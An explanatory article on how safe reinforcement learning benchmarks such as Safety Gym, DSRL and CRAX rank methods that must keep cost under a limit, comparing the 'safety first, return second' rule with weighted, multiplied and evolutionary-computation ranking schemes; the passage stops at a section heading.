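# Ranking by safety first and performance second: how the rule works and what it does to research incentives

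## Reward, cost and the cost limit in safe reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, which counts or weighs unsafe events along the way. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost within a limit. Researchers compare methods on shared sets of simulated tasks, called benchmarks. Many benchmarks rank every method that stays within the limit above every method that exceeds it, and only then rank by reward.

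### A robot among hazards

The usual example is a small simulated robot on an arena floor. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced the Safety Gym benchmark, which OpenAI released in 2019. In its Goal task, the robot has to reach a marked circle. Each time it arrives, the circle moves, and this continues for 1,000 time steps. The robot should also stay out of hazard zones scattered around the floor, though they don't block it. At each step, the robot reads its sensors and picks an action. The simplest model, Point, can turn and drive forwards or backwards.

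The policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into actions. In current work it is a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that the robot collects more reward. The robot earns a little reward for moving towards the goal and more for reaching it. An episode is one run from the start to the time limit. The return is the total reward for an episode, averaged over episodes, though benchmark tables often label it "reward". The averaging matters because the simulator shuffles the layout at the start of every episode, so the same policy does better in some episodes than in others.

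Training also involves chance. The network's initial values and the robot's early exploratory actions depend on a random starting number, called the seed. Two runs that differ only in the seed can produce quite different policies, so researchers repeat each run with several seeds and report the mean.

Like reward, cost is a number assigned at each step and added up over an episode, but it comes from unsafe events. In Safety Gym's standard tasks, it is 1 for every step on which something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise, so an episode's cost is its number of unsafe steps. Some benchmarks have tasks where the cost instead grows with how deep the robot goes into a hazard, so a cost of 25 does not mean 25 unsafe steps.

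The amount of return lost to safety varies a lot. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) shows the paths of two Point robots over a single episode of a similar Goal task. One robot, trained with a method that ignores cost, drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals. The other, trained with a method that takes the cost limit into account, went around most of the hazards and still reached 31. The loss was much larger in the original Safety Gym experiments, where one constrained method that Ray and colleagues tested kept only 24% of the return of its unconstrained counterpart, averaged over 18 tasks.

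### The constrained decision problem

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Adding a cost and a limit gives a constrained Markov decision process. Write $r_t$ and $c_t$ for the reward and cost at step $t$, $\pi$ for the policy and $T$ for the length of the episode. The policy's expected return and expected cost are

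$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1+r_2+\dots+r_T\,],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,c_1+c_2+\dots+c_T\,],$$

and the problem is to find the policy with the highest $J_R(\pi)$ among those that keep $J_C(\pi)\le d$.

The number $d$ is the cost limit. Ray and colleagues set it to 25 in their experiments, which allows the robot to do something unsafe 2.5% of the time in episodes of 1,000 steps. The Safety Gym tasks have no built-in limit, so users choose their own, and 25 has since become a common choice.

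The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an expected value, so the constraint restricts the average cost over episodes. Suppose one policy has a cost of exactly 25 in every episode, and another has a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth. Both average 25, and both satisfy the constraint. A policy that a benchmark marks "safe" may therefore do unsafe things in every episode, or do a great many of them in occasional episodes. As alternatives, Ray and colleagues mention a cap on the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some value, a cap on the average cost of the worst episodes, and a separate limit for each state. The constraint on average cost is the most widely adopted in the field, as Tomilin and colleagues note, and the benchmarks below all use it.

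Nobody can observe the expected cost directly, so benchmarks estimate it from a finite number of episodes. Tomilin and colleagues use 128 per policy. They count a policy as safe only when its cost is strictly below 25, whereas the formula above also allows a cost of exactly 25.

A cost limit matters only if it binds, meaning that the policy with the best return overall would break it. The cost of an unconstrained method is a rough guide to whether a limit binds. On the easiest level of the Goal task that Tomilin and colleagues used, the unconstrained method had an average cost of 100.4, so a limit of 25 binds. On the easiest level of a task in which a humanoid robot moves forward under a low ceiling, the unconstrained method's cost was 20.2, so the same limit would not have ruled out the policy it learned.

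### How a Lagrangian method works

One simple way to handle cost is to give it a fixed weight $\lambda$ and train the robot to maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. The weight is hard to choose. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) explains that too low a weight produces policies that violate the constraint, and too high a weight produces overcautious ones with poor returns. The right weight also depends on the units of reward. If every reward in a task becomes ten times larger, the best policy under the limit stays the same, but the weight that produces it becomes ten times larger too.

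Lagrangian methods adjust the price during training. They start from the expression

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\Big[J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)\Big]$$

and alternate between two steps. The first improves the policy a little, treating the current $\lambda$ as the price of cost. The second measures the policy's average cost and updates the price, which is called the Lagrange multiplier:

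$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. With $d=25$ and $\eta=0.01$, a measured cost of 100 raises the multiplier by 0.75, and a measured cost of 15 lowers it by 0.10. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation.

In the robot's case, the multiplier begins at zero, so the robot might first learn to reach goals by the shortest path, through the hazards, and its cost would climb well past 25. The multiplier then rises with every update, increasing the penalty for hazards until detours become worthwhile and the cost comes down. If the cost drops below 25, the multiplier starts to fall, detours become less worthwhile, and the robot goes back to taking some shortcuts through the hazards.

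The update rule leaves the multiplier unchanged only if the cost equals $d$, or if the multiplier is zero and the cost is at or below $d$. When the limit binds, the second case can't occur, because a multiplier of zero means the method maximises return alone, and the policy with the highest return has a cost above $d$. So if a Lagrangian method settles when the limit binds, it must settle at the limit, with no slack (the amount by which cost falls below the limit), provided that training finds the best policy for each value of the multiplier. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) makes the same point in terms of control engineering, where the cost limit is a "setpoint", like the temperature on a thermostat.

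Experimental results are mostly consistent with this. Tomilin and colleagues varied the general training settings of a Lagrangian method, such as its learning rate, on a task in which the robot pushes a block to a goal. Across the settings, the return ranged from 4.7 to 81.2, while the cost stayed between 24.6 and 25.1. The cost also changes with the limit. In a Goal task with ten seeds, Spoor and colleagues measured a cost of 9.1 under a limit of 10 and 25.5 under a limit of 25.

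The first of two qualifications is that the cost can overshoot the limit and oscillate around it. This happens because the multiplier adds up past violations, so it stays high for a while after the cost has come down and low for a while after the cost has started to rise. Stooke and colleagues saw this in a majority of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. In their experiments, they damped the swings with a PID (proportional, integral and derivative) controller, a standard device in engineering. It makes the multiplier respond to the current violation and the rate at which cost is rising, as well as to the accumulated total. A PID controller doesn't guarantee that the cost will stay within the limit, though. In the Goal task just mentioned, Spoor and colleagues' PID version had a cost of 27.5 against the limit of 10. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026)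 proposes another controller to reduce oscillation.

The other qualification is that some Lagrangian runs end well below a binding cost limit. On the easiest level of a task in which a humanoid has to run without exceeding a speed limit, Tomilin and colleagues' unconstrained method had a cost of 1,153, while their Lagrangian method ended at 12.0. This may be because the software compares the cost per step with the cost limit divided by the full length of an episode. A humanoid that falls ends its episode early, so its total cost can stay far below the limit of 25 even when its cost per step is exactly on target.

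### The benchmarks

Safety Gym combines three robots, three tasks and two levels of hazard density to make its 18 constrained tasks. Ray and colleagues ran each method with three seeds per task.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on maintained software and added a library of 16 algorithms and new robots and tasks, including a group of speed-limit tasks. Its tables divide each cost by the limit of 25, so a normalized cost of 1.00 or less meets the limit, and divide each return by that of an unconstrained method.

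*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents DSRL, a benchmark for offline learning, in which a method learns only from recorded episodes. The recordings come from 38 tasks in three simulators, one of them for driving. DSRL also reports cost as a multiple of the limit, but it averages each figure over three limits and three seeds. A method can therefore average below 1 even if it exceeded one of the limits.

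CRAX appeared in June 2026. It runs simulations on graphics processors, which makes long training runs and many repetitions practical. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Tomilin and colleagues used it to compare seven safe methods and one unconstrained method, with a cost limit of 25 and ten seeds.

### The families of methods

Most of the methods in these benchmarks' tables are variations on a few general-purpose algorithms, mainly PPO (proximal policy optimization), which improves a policy in small steps. The methods differ in how they handle cost.

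| Family | Examples | What the method does with cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | PPO, TRPO | Ignores it |
| Fixed penalty | PPOCost | Subtracts it from reward at a set price |
| Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian (PPOLag), TRPO-Lagrangian, RCPO | Adjusts the price by the update rule above |
| PID-Lagrangian | PPOPID, CPPO-PID | Adjusts the price with a PID controller |
| Penalty | P3O, IPO | Adds a penalty tied to the limit; P3O raises its weight while cost is too high |
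| Trust-region | CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS, CUP | Restricts how far each update can move the policy and builds the cost limit into the update |
| Imitation of safe data | BC-Safe | Copies only recorded episodes that met the limit |

The boundaries are not firm. *CSPO* (2026), for example, separates FOCOPS and CUP from CPO and PCPO because CPO and PCPO rely on heavier, second-order mathematics. Two methods in CRAX fit none of the rows. CRPO takes a step to improve reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and a step to reduce cost when it isn't. PPOSauté adds the remaining safety budget to the robot's observations. DSRL has its own offline methods, including BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, which add a Lagrange multiplier to existing offline algorithms.

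Like the Lagrangian methods, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO adjust according to whether the cost is above or below $d$, and they also end up at the limit. On the easiest Goal task in CRAX, their average costs were 25.2, 25.1 and 24.8, compared with 24.9 for both PPOLag and PPOPID. PPOCost, whose penalty for cost doesn't depend on the limit, ended at 10.2. Its return was 27.1, while the other five methods had returns of 33 to 37. BC-Safe isn't drawn towards the limit either, because it copies only episodes that met the limit, and most of those were presumably below it. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks in DSRL, Liu and colleagues measured its average cost at 0.60 of the limit.

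## The ranking rule and its close relatives

On the easiest Goal task in CRAX, five methods ended within 0.2 of the cost limit, so their order depends heavily on the exact ranking rule. Write $(R_A, C_A)$ for the return and cost of method A, $(R_B, C_B)$ for those of method B on the same task, and $d$ for the cost limit. Under the usual rule, A ranks above B when

$$C_A\le d<C_B\quad\text{or}\quad\big(C_A\le d,\;\;C_B\le d\;\text{ and }\;R_A>R_B\big).$$

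Method A ranks above method B if only A meets the limit, or if both meet it and A has the higher return. Two methods that both exceed the limit stay unranked. The order is lexicographic, like alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters match. Here, pass or fail corresponds to the first letter and return to the second.

The rule combines three choices that a benchmark's designers could make separately: setting a pass mark, ignoring cost differences on each side of it, and using return to break ties.

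Setting the pass mark means picking a value for $d$ and deciding whether a cost of exactly $d$ passes. The second choice can decide a result. CRAX has a task in which a robot arm reaches for a target among hazards. At the hardest level, CRPO had a return of 140.0 and a cost of 25.0, while FOCOPS had a return of 125.4 and a cost of 24.2. Tomilin and colleagues require a cost below 25 and credit CRPO with no first places at that level, so FOCOPS ranked first on this task. CRPO would have ranked first if a cost of 25.0 had passed.

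Discarding cost differences means that, under a limit of 25, costs of 3 and 24 count as equally safe, and costs of 26 and 260 as equally unsafe. A benchmark could have a pass mark without discarding these differences, for example by ranking the failing methods by how far they exceed the limit.

Return is the natural tie-break because the methods are designed to maximise it. But the methods that pass could also be ranked by the cost of their worst episodes or the cost they accumulate during training.

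### From Safety Gym to CRAX

The early version of the rule was less blunt than the later ones. Ray and colleagues ranked every agent that failed the constraint below every agent that satisfied it. They presented this as one of a few common rules and noted that other situations would need different ones. They compared two agents that both satisfied the constraint by their return and cost rate, the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. One agent "dominates" another if, after the same amount of training, it does better on one of these measures and at least as well on the other.

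Ray and colleagues used the cost rate because they cared about safety during training as well as in the finished policy. With their episode length and limit, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that the average training episode met the limit. They counted all costs, not only those above the limit, because they reasoned that equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk. They acknowledged one weakness of the measure, which is that a run whose cost varies widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

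Dominance can leave two agents unranked, as it did in the results of "Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning". The paper averages each method's results over the 18 Safety Gym tasks, as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's. TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.331 and a cost rate of 0.265. PPO-Lagrangian had a lower return, 0.24, and a lower cost rate, 0.245, so neither dominates the other. If return alone had been the tie-break, TRPO-Lagrangian would have ranked higher.

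They also allowed some tolerance in these averages, requiring the average violation to be zero "or within noise of zero" without putting a number on the noise. A run's violation was its cost above the limit, or zero if it stayed within the limit, divided by the excess of unconstrained PPO. Runs under the limit therefore could not offset violations in other runs. The average violation was 0.018 for TRPO-Lagrangian, 0.026 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.593 for CPO. All three would have failed a strict test of zero, but with the tolerance, the two Lagrangian methods presumably pass and CPO fails.

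DSRL, the offline benchmark, uses a simpler version of the rule. Liu and colleagues list four criteria in order of importance: compliance with the safety constraint, reward, generalisation to unfamiliar conditions, and resistance to misleading outliers in the recorded data. Their main results table covers the first two, with safe agents in bold, unsafe ones in grey, and the highest-reward safe agent in blue. According to the caption, lower cost is better only "up to threshold 1", where 1 is the cost limit.

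On a Goal task with a car-like robot, for example, BCQ-Lag had a normalized reward of 0.47 and a cost of 0.78, so it is shown in blue. BC-Safe was well inside the limit, with a cost of 0.28, but its reward was only 0.24, so it is shown in bold but not blue. BEAR-Lag had a reward of 0.61, but its cost of 1.13 was over the limit, so it is shown in grey.

CRAX turns the same idea into a count. A method gets a "win" on a task if it has the highest reward of all the methods with a cost below 25. The method in second place gets no credit, however close it came. Tomilin and colleagues add up the wins over all tasks and levels, and also report the percentage of tasks on which each method was safe.

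Unlike the rule of Ray and colleagues, the later versions do not allow for noise, treat two safe methods as possibly not comparable, or count the cost incurred during training. Leaving out training cost makes sense in DSRL, because an offline method does nothing unsafe while it trains. The omission matters more in CRAX, where methods do act during training. P3O finished the easiest level of the humanoid speed-limit task with a cost of 19.3, comfortably within the limit. During training, however, its cost exceeded the limit by more than 25 on average, which put it at more than double the limit. Tomilin and colleagues report this in an appendix, where they measure violations during training for four of the methods, but the measure does not affect wins.

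*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) softened the rule again. It tested a new method, LSPC-O, on the DSRL tasks and followed DSRL's colours, but also gave blue to any agent that was safer than the best safe agent and came within 0.05 of its normalized return. On the CarCircle task, the best safe return was 0.75, from a method whose cost was 0.95 of the limit. LSPC-O had a return of 0.72 and a cost of 0.04. Under the original DSRL rule, only the first method would get blue, even though LSPC-O almost eliminated the cost and its return was only 0.03 lower. Under the variant, both methods count as best.

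The 0.05 margin is also a cutoff, so a safer agent whose return is 0.06 below the best safe agent's gets no credit for its lower cost. The margin doesn't help methods just above the cost limit either. Measuring it from the best safe agent, rather than between each pair of agents, may have been chosen only for convenience, but it prevents circular rankings. Suppose the rule for every pair were "if the returns are within 0.05, the lower cost wins; otherwise the higher return wins". Take three safe agents with returns of 0.75, 0.71 and 0.67 and costs of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The 0.71 agent beats the 0.75 agent on cost, and the 0.67 agent beats the 0.71 agent on cost. But the 0.75 agent beats the 0.67 agent on return, so the pairwise rule can't put the three in order.

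### The older rule in evolutionary computation

Nearly the same rule has a longer history in evolutionary computation, where algorithms search for good solutions by varying a population of candidates and keeping the better ones. In a constrained problem, each candidate has an objective value to minimise and a set of constraints to satisfy. A candidate that satisfies them all is feasible. In 2000, the engineer Kalyanmoy Deb proposed three rules for comparing two candidates:

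- A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
- Of two feasible candidates, the one with the better objective value wins.
- Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller total violation wins.

Hellwig and Beyer (2018), in *Benchmarking evolutionary algorithms for single objective real-valued constrained optimization*, call this a lexicographic ordering and note that it is also called "superiority of feasible solutions". The first two rules match the ones in safe reinforcement learning, but the third doesn't, because DSRL and CRAX don't rank failures.

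Evolutionary algorithms need the third rule because they use the comparison to steer the search, and feasible candidates can be very rare. Hellwig and Beyer reviewed the test problems from competitions at the IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC) and found that in 100 of the 112 problems from 2017, feasible candidates made up no more than 0.1% of the search space. An algorithm that starts with only infeasible candidates needs a way to rank them by how close they are to being feasible. A safe reinforcement learning benchmark applies its rule only after training, and the methods have their own ways of reducing cost during training.

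The third rule can still be useful for grading. On one of the harder DSRL tasks, in which a robot has to press the right buttons, all seven methods exceeded the limit, with normalized costs from 1.10 to 4.30. All seven are therefore grey, and there is no winner. Deb's rules would put BC-Safe first because its cost of 1.10 is the lowest. *Problem Definitions and Evaluation Criteria for the CEC 2006 Special Session* (Liang, Runarsson and colleagues, 2006) contains a more extreme case. Nobody had yet found a feasible solution to one of its 24 test problems, and the best solution the organisers could offer was "a little infeasible".

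The organisers also had to decide how closely a candidate must satisfy a constraint. Some of their constraints are equations, which a randomised search will almost never satisfy exactly, so Liang and colleagues accepted any solution within 0.0001 of equality. Unlike the "noise" of Ray and colleagues, this tolerance is a fixed number that everyone can apply in the same way.

Comparing whole algorithms takes more than Deb's rules, because each algorithm runs many times. Hellwig and Beyer complain that the 2006 report gives no procedure for this, and that they couldn't work out from the published results how the organisers had ranked the entrants. The 2010 competition was clearer. According to Suganthan (2010), in *Comparison of Results on the 2010 CEC Benchmark Function Set*, each algorithm ran 25 times on each problem, and a run counted as feasible if it found at least one feasible solution.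 The organisers then sorted the algorithms into three tiers:

- Algorithms with 25 feasible runs came first, ranked by their mean objective value.
- Algorithms with between 1 and 24 feasible runs came next, ranked by the share of runs that were feasible.
- Algorithms with no feasible runs came last, ranked by the size of their violations.

The CEC's top tier requires every run to pass separately, which is stricter than CRAX, where cost is averaged over ten seeds before the limit is applied. Suppose nine seeds end with a cost of 24 and the tenth with a cost of 30. The average is 24.6, so the method passes under CRAX. If each seed had to pass separately, the method would rank below every method with ten safe seeds, whatever its return.

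The 2010 CEC competition also combined results across problems differently from CRAX, which counts first places. The organisers added up each algorithm's ranks over all 36 problem settings (18 problems, each in a smaller and a larger version). The choice makes a big difference in their data. The algorithms CDEb6e6rl and ECHT came first or joint first eight and seven times respectively, so counting first places would put CDEb6e6rl slightly ahead. But CDEb6e6rl also finished tenth or worse on many problems, and its average rank was 7.11, against 4.11 for ECHT. In the final standings, ECHT came second of twelve and CDEb6e6rl eighth.

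Hellwig and Beyer consider putting feasible solutions first a suitable basis for ranking, and say that benchmarks that order solutions differently need to justify it convincingly. But they doubt that a mean objective value of $10^{-11}$ should beat one of $10^{-10}$ when both algorithms have in effect found the optimum at zero. They also consider the choice of performance measures partly subjective, so they relay a recommendation to combine several orderings into a consensus ranking. Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks could do the same, for example by combining a ranking on return with one on training cost.

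The versions described so far agree that a passing result beats a failing one. They differ in how they order results within each group.

| Version | Two results that pass | Two results that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | Better on return or training cost rate, and no worse on the other; otherwise undecided | Unranked |
| DSRL and CRAX | Higher return | Unranked |
| Koirala and colleagues | Higher return, but safer agents within 0.05 of the best share first place | Unranked |
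| Deb's rules | Better objective value | Smaller violation |

### Three rules without a hard pass mark

A strict lexicographic order on cost ranks methods from lowest cost to highest and uses return only to break exact ties. Measured costs are rarely identical, so this is close to ranking by cost alone. A robot that never moved would do very well, as long as it didn't start in a hazard. The benchmarks' rule is different because it stops rewarding lower cost once a method has met the limit, although the phrase "safety first" could suggest the strict order.

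A weighted sum scores each method as $R-wC$, which applies the fixed penalty from PPOCost's training to ranking. Unlike Deb's rules, it has a weight $w$ to tune, but it needs no limit. Penalty functions in evolutionary computation use the same idea. Liang and colleagues trace them back to the 1940s and describe them as historically the most common way to handle constraints.

A multiplied score is the return times a safety factor between 0 and 1, and some driving benchmarks use one. For example, the factor could be $\min(1,\,d/C)$, where $C$ is the cost and $d$ is the limit. This leaves the return unchanged if the cost is within the limit and halves it if the cost is twice the limit. If the factor is instead 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the multiplied score gives the same winner as the safety-first rule, provided that some passing method has a positive return.

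Multiplying reward by a safety penalty can improve an unsafe method's score when its reward is negative. One method in DSRL had a normalized reward of −0.13 and a cost of 1.24 on a button-pressing task. Dividing −0.13 by 1.24 gives about −0.10, which is higher than the score without the penalty.

### A worked example: Point Goal

The results from the easiest Goal task in CRAX show how the choice of rule changes the ranking. The table ranks the methods under the benchmark's own rule with a cost limit of 25, a weighted sum with $w=1$, and the multiplied score with the factor $\min(1,\,25/C)$. The returns and costs come from Tomilin and colleagues, and the weighted and multiplied scores are calculated from them.

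| Method | Return | Cost | Place under the rule | Weighted sum (place) | Multiplied score (place) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 34.3 | 24.9 | 1 | 9.4 (3) | 34.3 (2) |
| PPOPID | 34.0 | 24.9 | 2 | 9.1 (4) | 34.0 (3) |
| CRPO | 33.2 | 24.8 | 3 | 8.4 (joint 5) | 33.2 (5) |
| PPOCost | 27.1 | 10.2 | 4 | 16.9 (1) | 27.1 (6) |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 25.1 | fails | 12.1 (2) | 37.1 (1) |
| P3O | 33.6 | 25.2 | fails | 8.4 (joint 5) | 33.3 (4) |
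| PPOSauté | 33.9 | 94.0 | fails | −60.1 (7) | 9.0 (8) |
| PPO | 36.6 | 100.4 | fails | −63.8 (8) | 9.1 (7) |

Each rule has a different winner. PPOLag wins under the benchmark's rule. PPOCost wins under the weighted sum, as expected, because it trains on reward minus cost and Tomilin and colleagues also gave cost a weight of 1. FOCOPS wins under the multiplied score. It has the highest return of all eight methods, including unconstrained PPO, but its cost is 0.1 over the limit.

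A strict order on cost would put PPOCost first, followed by CRPO, PPOLag and PPOPID. The last two have the same cost to one decimal place, so the tie-break on return would apply, which is rare. Deb's rules would keep the four passing methods in their current order and rank the failures by violation: FOCOPS fifth, P3O sixth, PPOSauté seventh and PPO last.

The benchmark's rule differs from a weighted sum in the exchange rate it sets between return and cost. A weighted sum uses the same rate everywhere, so if $w=1$, one more unit of cost always cancels out one more unit of return. Under the benchmark's rule, the rate is zero on the passing side, so PPOLag isn't penalized for having a cost 14.7 higher than PPOCost's. At the limit, no amount of extra return can make up for the cost that takes an algorithm over it. FOCOPS earns 2.9 more return than PPOLag but ranks below it because an extra cost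 of 0.2 puts it over the limit, and it would still rank below if its return were 3,720.

No weight $w$ lets PPOLag, the winner under the benchmark's rule, win under a weighted sum. PPOLag's return is 7.2 higher than PPOCost's and its cost is 14.7 higher, so it beats PPOCost only if $w$ is below 7.2/14.7, or about 0.49. Its return is 2.9 lower than that of FOCOPS and its cost is 0.2 lower, so it beats FOCOPS only if $w$ is above 2.9/0.2, or 14.5. FOCOPS comes first for every weight from zero up to about 0.68, and PPOCost comes first for every higher weight.

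The jump also makes the ranking sensitive to small changes in the limit. If the limit were 25.2 instead of 25, FOCOPS would go from failing to first place, and PPOLag would drop to second. P3O, whose cost is 25.2, would come fourth if a cost equal to the limit passes, and would fail if the cost has to be below it. If the limit were 20, only PPOCost would pass, so it would win with the lowest return of the eight methods. The weighted sum has no limit, so its ranking wouldn't change. The multiplied score would change only gradually. With a limit of 20 in the factor, FOCOPS would still be first, at 29.6, and PPOCost would rise from sixth to fourth.

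Recalculating the rankings for a limit of 20 illustrates the rule but doesn't predict which method would be best under that limit. PPO and PPOCost don't use a limit, but Tomilin and colleagues trained the other six methods for a limit of 25. Had they trained those six for a limit of 20, most would probably have ended near 20, with somewhat lower returns.

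## The case for a cutoff

On the easiest Goal task in CRAX, the benchmark's rule ranked PPOLag above PPOCost, whose cost was less than half as high, and failed FOCOPS for exceeding the limit by 0.1. Four premises together would justify both decisions:

- Lowering cost further below the limit brings no useful gain in safety.
- A limit states the level of safety that people want, whereas nobody can tell in advance what level a penalty weight will produce.
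- A high return must not make up for harm.
- The limit has a meaning outside the benchmark.

### The saturation argument

The first premise comes from Ray and colleagues, who argued that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost "no longer makes the system meaningfully or usefully safer". They used this to explain why they preferred constraints to multi-objective reinforcement learning, which treats return and safety as two goals to trade off. The cost limit in a constraint marks the saturation point, and the multi-objective approach has no standard equivalent.

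If this is right, the rule should treat PPOCost's cost of 10.2 and PPOLag's 24.9 the same. Giving credit for the lower cost would do some damage, because it would favour robots that give up part of their task to avoid something harmless. Return would still be useful for separating the passing methods. As Tomilin and colleagues point out, a robot within its safety budget can still increase its return by finding a better strategy.

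The problem with a cutoff is that, in these benchmarks, a lower cost means fewer unsafe steps even below the limit. In Safety Gym, an unsafe step may mean entering a hazard, hitting a fragile vase or touching a moving obstacle, and a policy with a cost of 3 has 21 fewer of these steps per episode than a policy with a cost of 24. Ray and colleagues made the same point when defending their measure of cost during training, writing that "a lower cost rate means that fewer unsafe things happened".

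A vase broken during training stays broken afterward, so the two arguments don't concern different things just because the limit applies to the finished policy and the cost rate to training. Whether the premise holds seems to depend on the kind of harm, so we can test it on three cases.

In CRAX's speed tasks, the cost is 1 for each step on which the robot exceeds a set speed and 0 otherwise. Slowing down further below that speed doesn't reduce the cost, so the cost signal already has a cutoff. The cost limit of 25 adds a second cutoff, which allows 25 steps of speeding per episode. Even though all speeds below the set speed are equally safe, that doesn't justify treating 3 steps of speeding the same as 24.

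Suppose the body can tolerate a toxic substance up to some total dose. Half that dose and nine tenths of it are equally harmless, so the premise holds. The total is also the right thing to measure. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) gives total exposure and fuel as examples of quantities that suit a cumulative budget. The limit would have to apply to each person, though, because a limit on the average could leave some people poisoned. Similarly, a policy can meet its budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions, a problem that *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to solve.

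Cutting collisions with people from 24 to three is an improvement, and so is cutting them from three to zero. The premise that further safety gains stop mattering past some point therefore fails for these collisions unless that point is zero.

Safety Gym's navigation tasks are closest to the third case. A weaker defence of the rule is still that somebody might decide that 25 unsafe steps are tolerable and that further effort should go into return. But the limit would then be a decision about acceptable risk, and its authority would depend on who made it and why.

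### Limits and penalty weights

The second premise, that penalty weights are hard to choose, has better support. Ray and colleagues explain that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right weight before training.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same case for deep learning in general and give two examples. In the first, they wanted to train a neural network with at least half of its parameters set to zero. Finding a suitable penalty weight by repeatedly narrowing a range took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can solve the problem in one. In the second, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of the penalty weights they tried hit that target, but a Lagrangian method did, using step sizes that spanned orders of magnitude.

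Sometimes no weight works at all. Ramirez and colleagues use the problem of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x\le\epsilon$. If $\epsilon=0.5$, the solution is $x=\pi/6$, where $\cos x$ is about 0.87. The penalised version is to minimise

$$\cos x + c\,\sin x .$$

For any $c\ge 0$, this function has no dip between the ends of the range, so its minimum is at one of the ends. The value is 1 at $x=0$ and $c$ at $x=\pi/2$. A weight below 1 gives $x=\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is twice the limit. A weight above 1 gives $x=0$, which is well within the limit but has the worst possible objective value. Similarly, PPOLag lost under every weight on the Goal task.

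In reinforcement learning, mixing policies can in principle get around this. A robot could toss a coin before each episode to choose between a policy with a cost of 10 and one with a cost of 40. Its average cost would be 25, and its average return would be halfway between the two policies' returns. Mixtures like this fill in the dents in the trade-off curve between return and cost. If at least one policy has a cost below the limit, there is then some weight on cost for which the best policy within the limit scores at least as high as any other. But the designer still has to find that weight, and if policies tie, it doesn't determine which one to use.

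A more serious objection is that this argument applies only to training. By the time a benchmark ranks the methods, their costs and returns are known, so nobody has to predict what a weight will do. A benchmark could train methods with a limit and rank them with a weighted sum.

There are still reasons to use the limit in the evaluation. Setting a weight requires deciding how much cost a unit of return is worth, and in a simulator a unit of return may only measure progress towards a circle. A limit needs only the units of cost. It is also easier to hold people to. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a stated level is a claim that others can check, and that relaxing it is a visible change. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. Finally, most constrained methods are given the limit to satisfy, so it is reasonable to test whether they stay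 within it.

These are good reasons for a benchmark to publish a limit and report which methods met it, but not for it to ignore cost differences among the methods that passed or among those that failed.

### Whether return can buy harm

The third premise is probably the most intuitive. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model required to produce no unsafe responses. If its developers train it with a fixed penalty, it may still produce a few in exchange for slightly more helpful answers, a trade nobody agreed to. In a constrained problem, a solution that breaks the requirement is ruled out, however well it performs otherwise.

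However, a steep penalty could prevent most such trades without a cutoff. Suppose a benchmark charged only for cost above the limit:

$$\text{score}=R-w\,\max(0,\;C-d).$$

On the Goal task, FOCOPS had a return of 37.2 and exceeded the limit by 0.1. With $w$ above 29, it would rank below PPOLag, whose return was 34.3. With $w$ above 101, it would also rank below PPOCost, which had the lowest return of the passing methods. The whole ranking would then match the one produced by Deb's rules from evolutionary computation.

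With any finite penalty, a higher return can offset a very small violation. If $w=110$, going over the limit by 0.01 subtracts only 1.1 points of return. Under a cutoff, no return is high enough to make up for it.

Whether a cutoff is better therefore depends on what happens at the limit. Ramirez and colleagues mention models built to run on a device, which don't ship if they exceed their memory budget. A model that is slightly too large is as useless as one that is far too large, so a cutoff fits this case exactly. With a count of unsafe steps, an average of 25.01 is barely worse than 25, and the difference in harm doesn't justify a sudden drop in rank. The remaining argument for a cutoff is that if developers can offset small violations with better performance, they may come to treat the requirement as negotiable. That is a reasonable concern, but a published and very steep penalty would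 address most of it. Ramirez and colleagues exclude from their criticism training methods that penalise only the violation.

The premise that cost is harm also causes a problem for how the rule ranks algorithms that pass the cutoff. PPOLag beat PPOCost by earning 7.2 more return at 14.7 more cost. If cost is harm, the rule rewards gaining return by doing more harm. A defender of the rule has to say either that cost below the limit is harmless, which is the saturation argument again, or that somebody with the authority to accept the harm has done so.

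### The argument for a limit of zero

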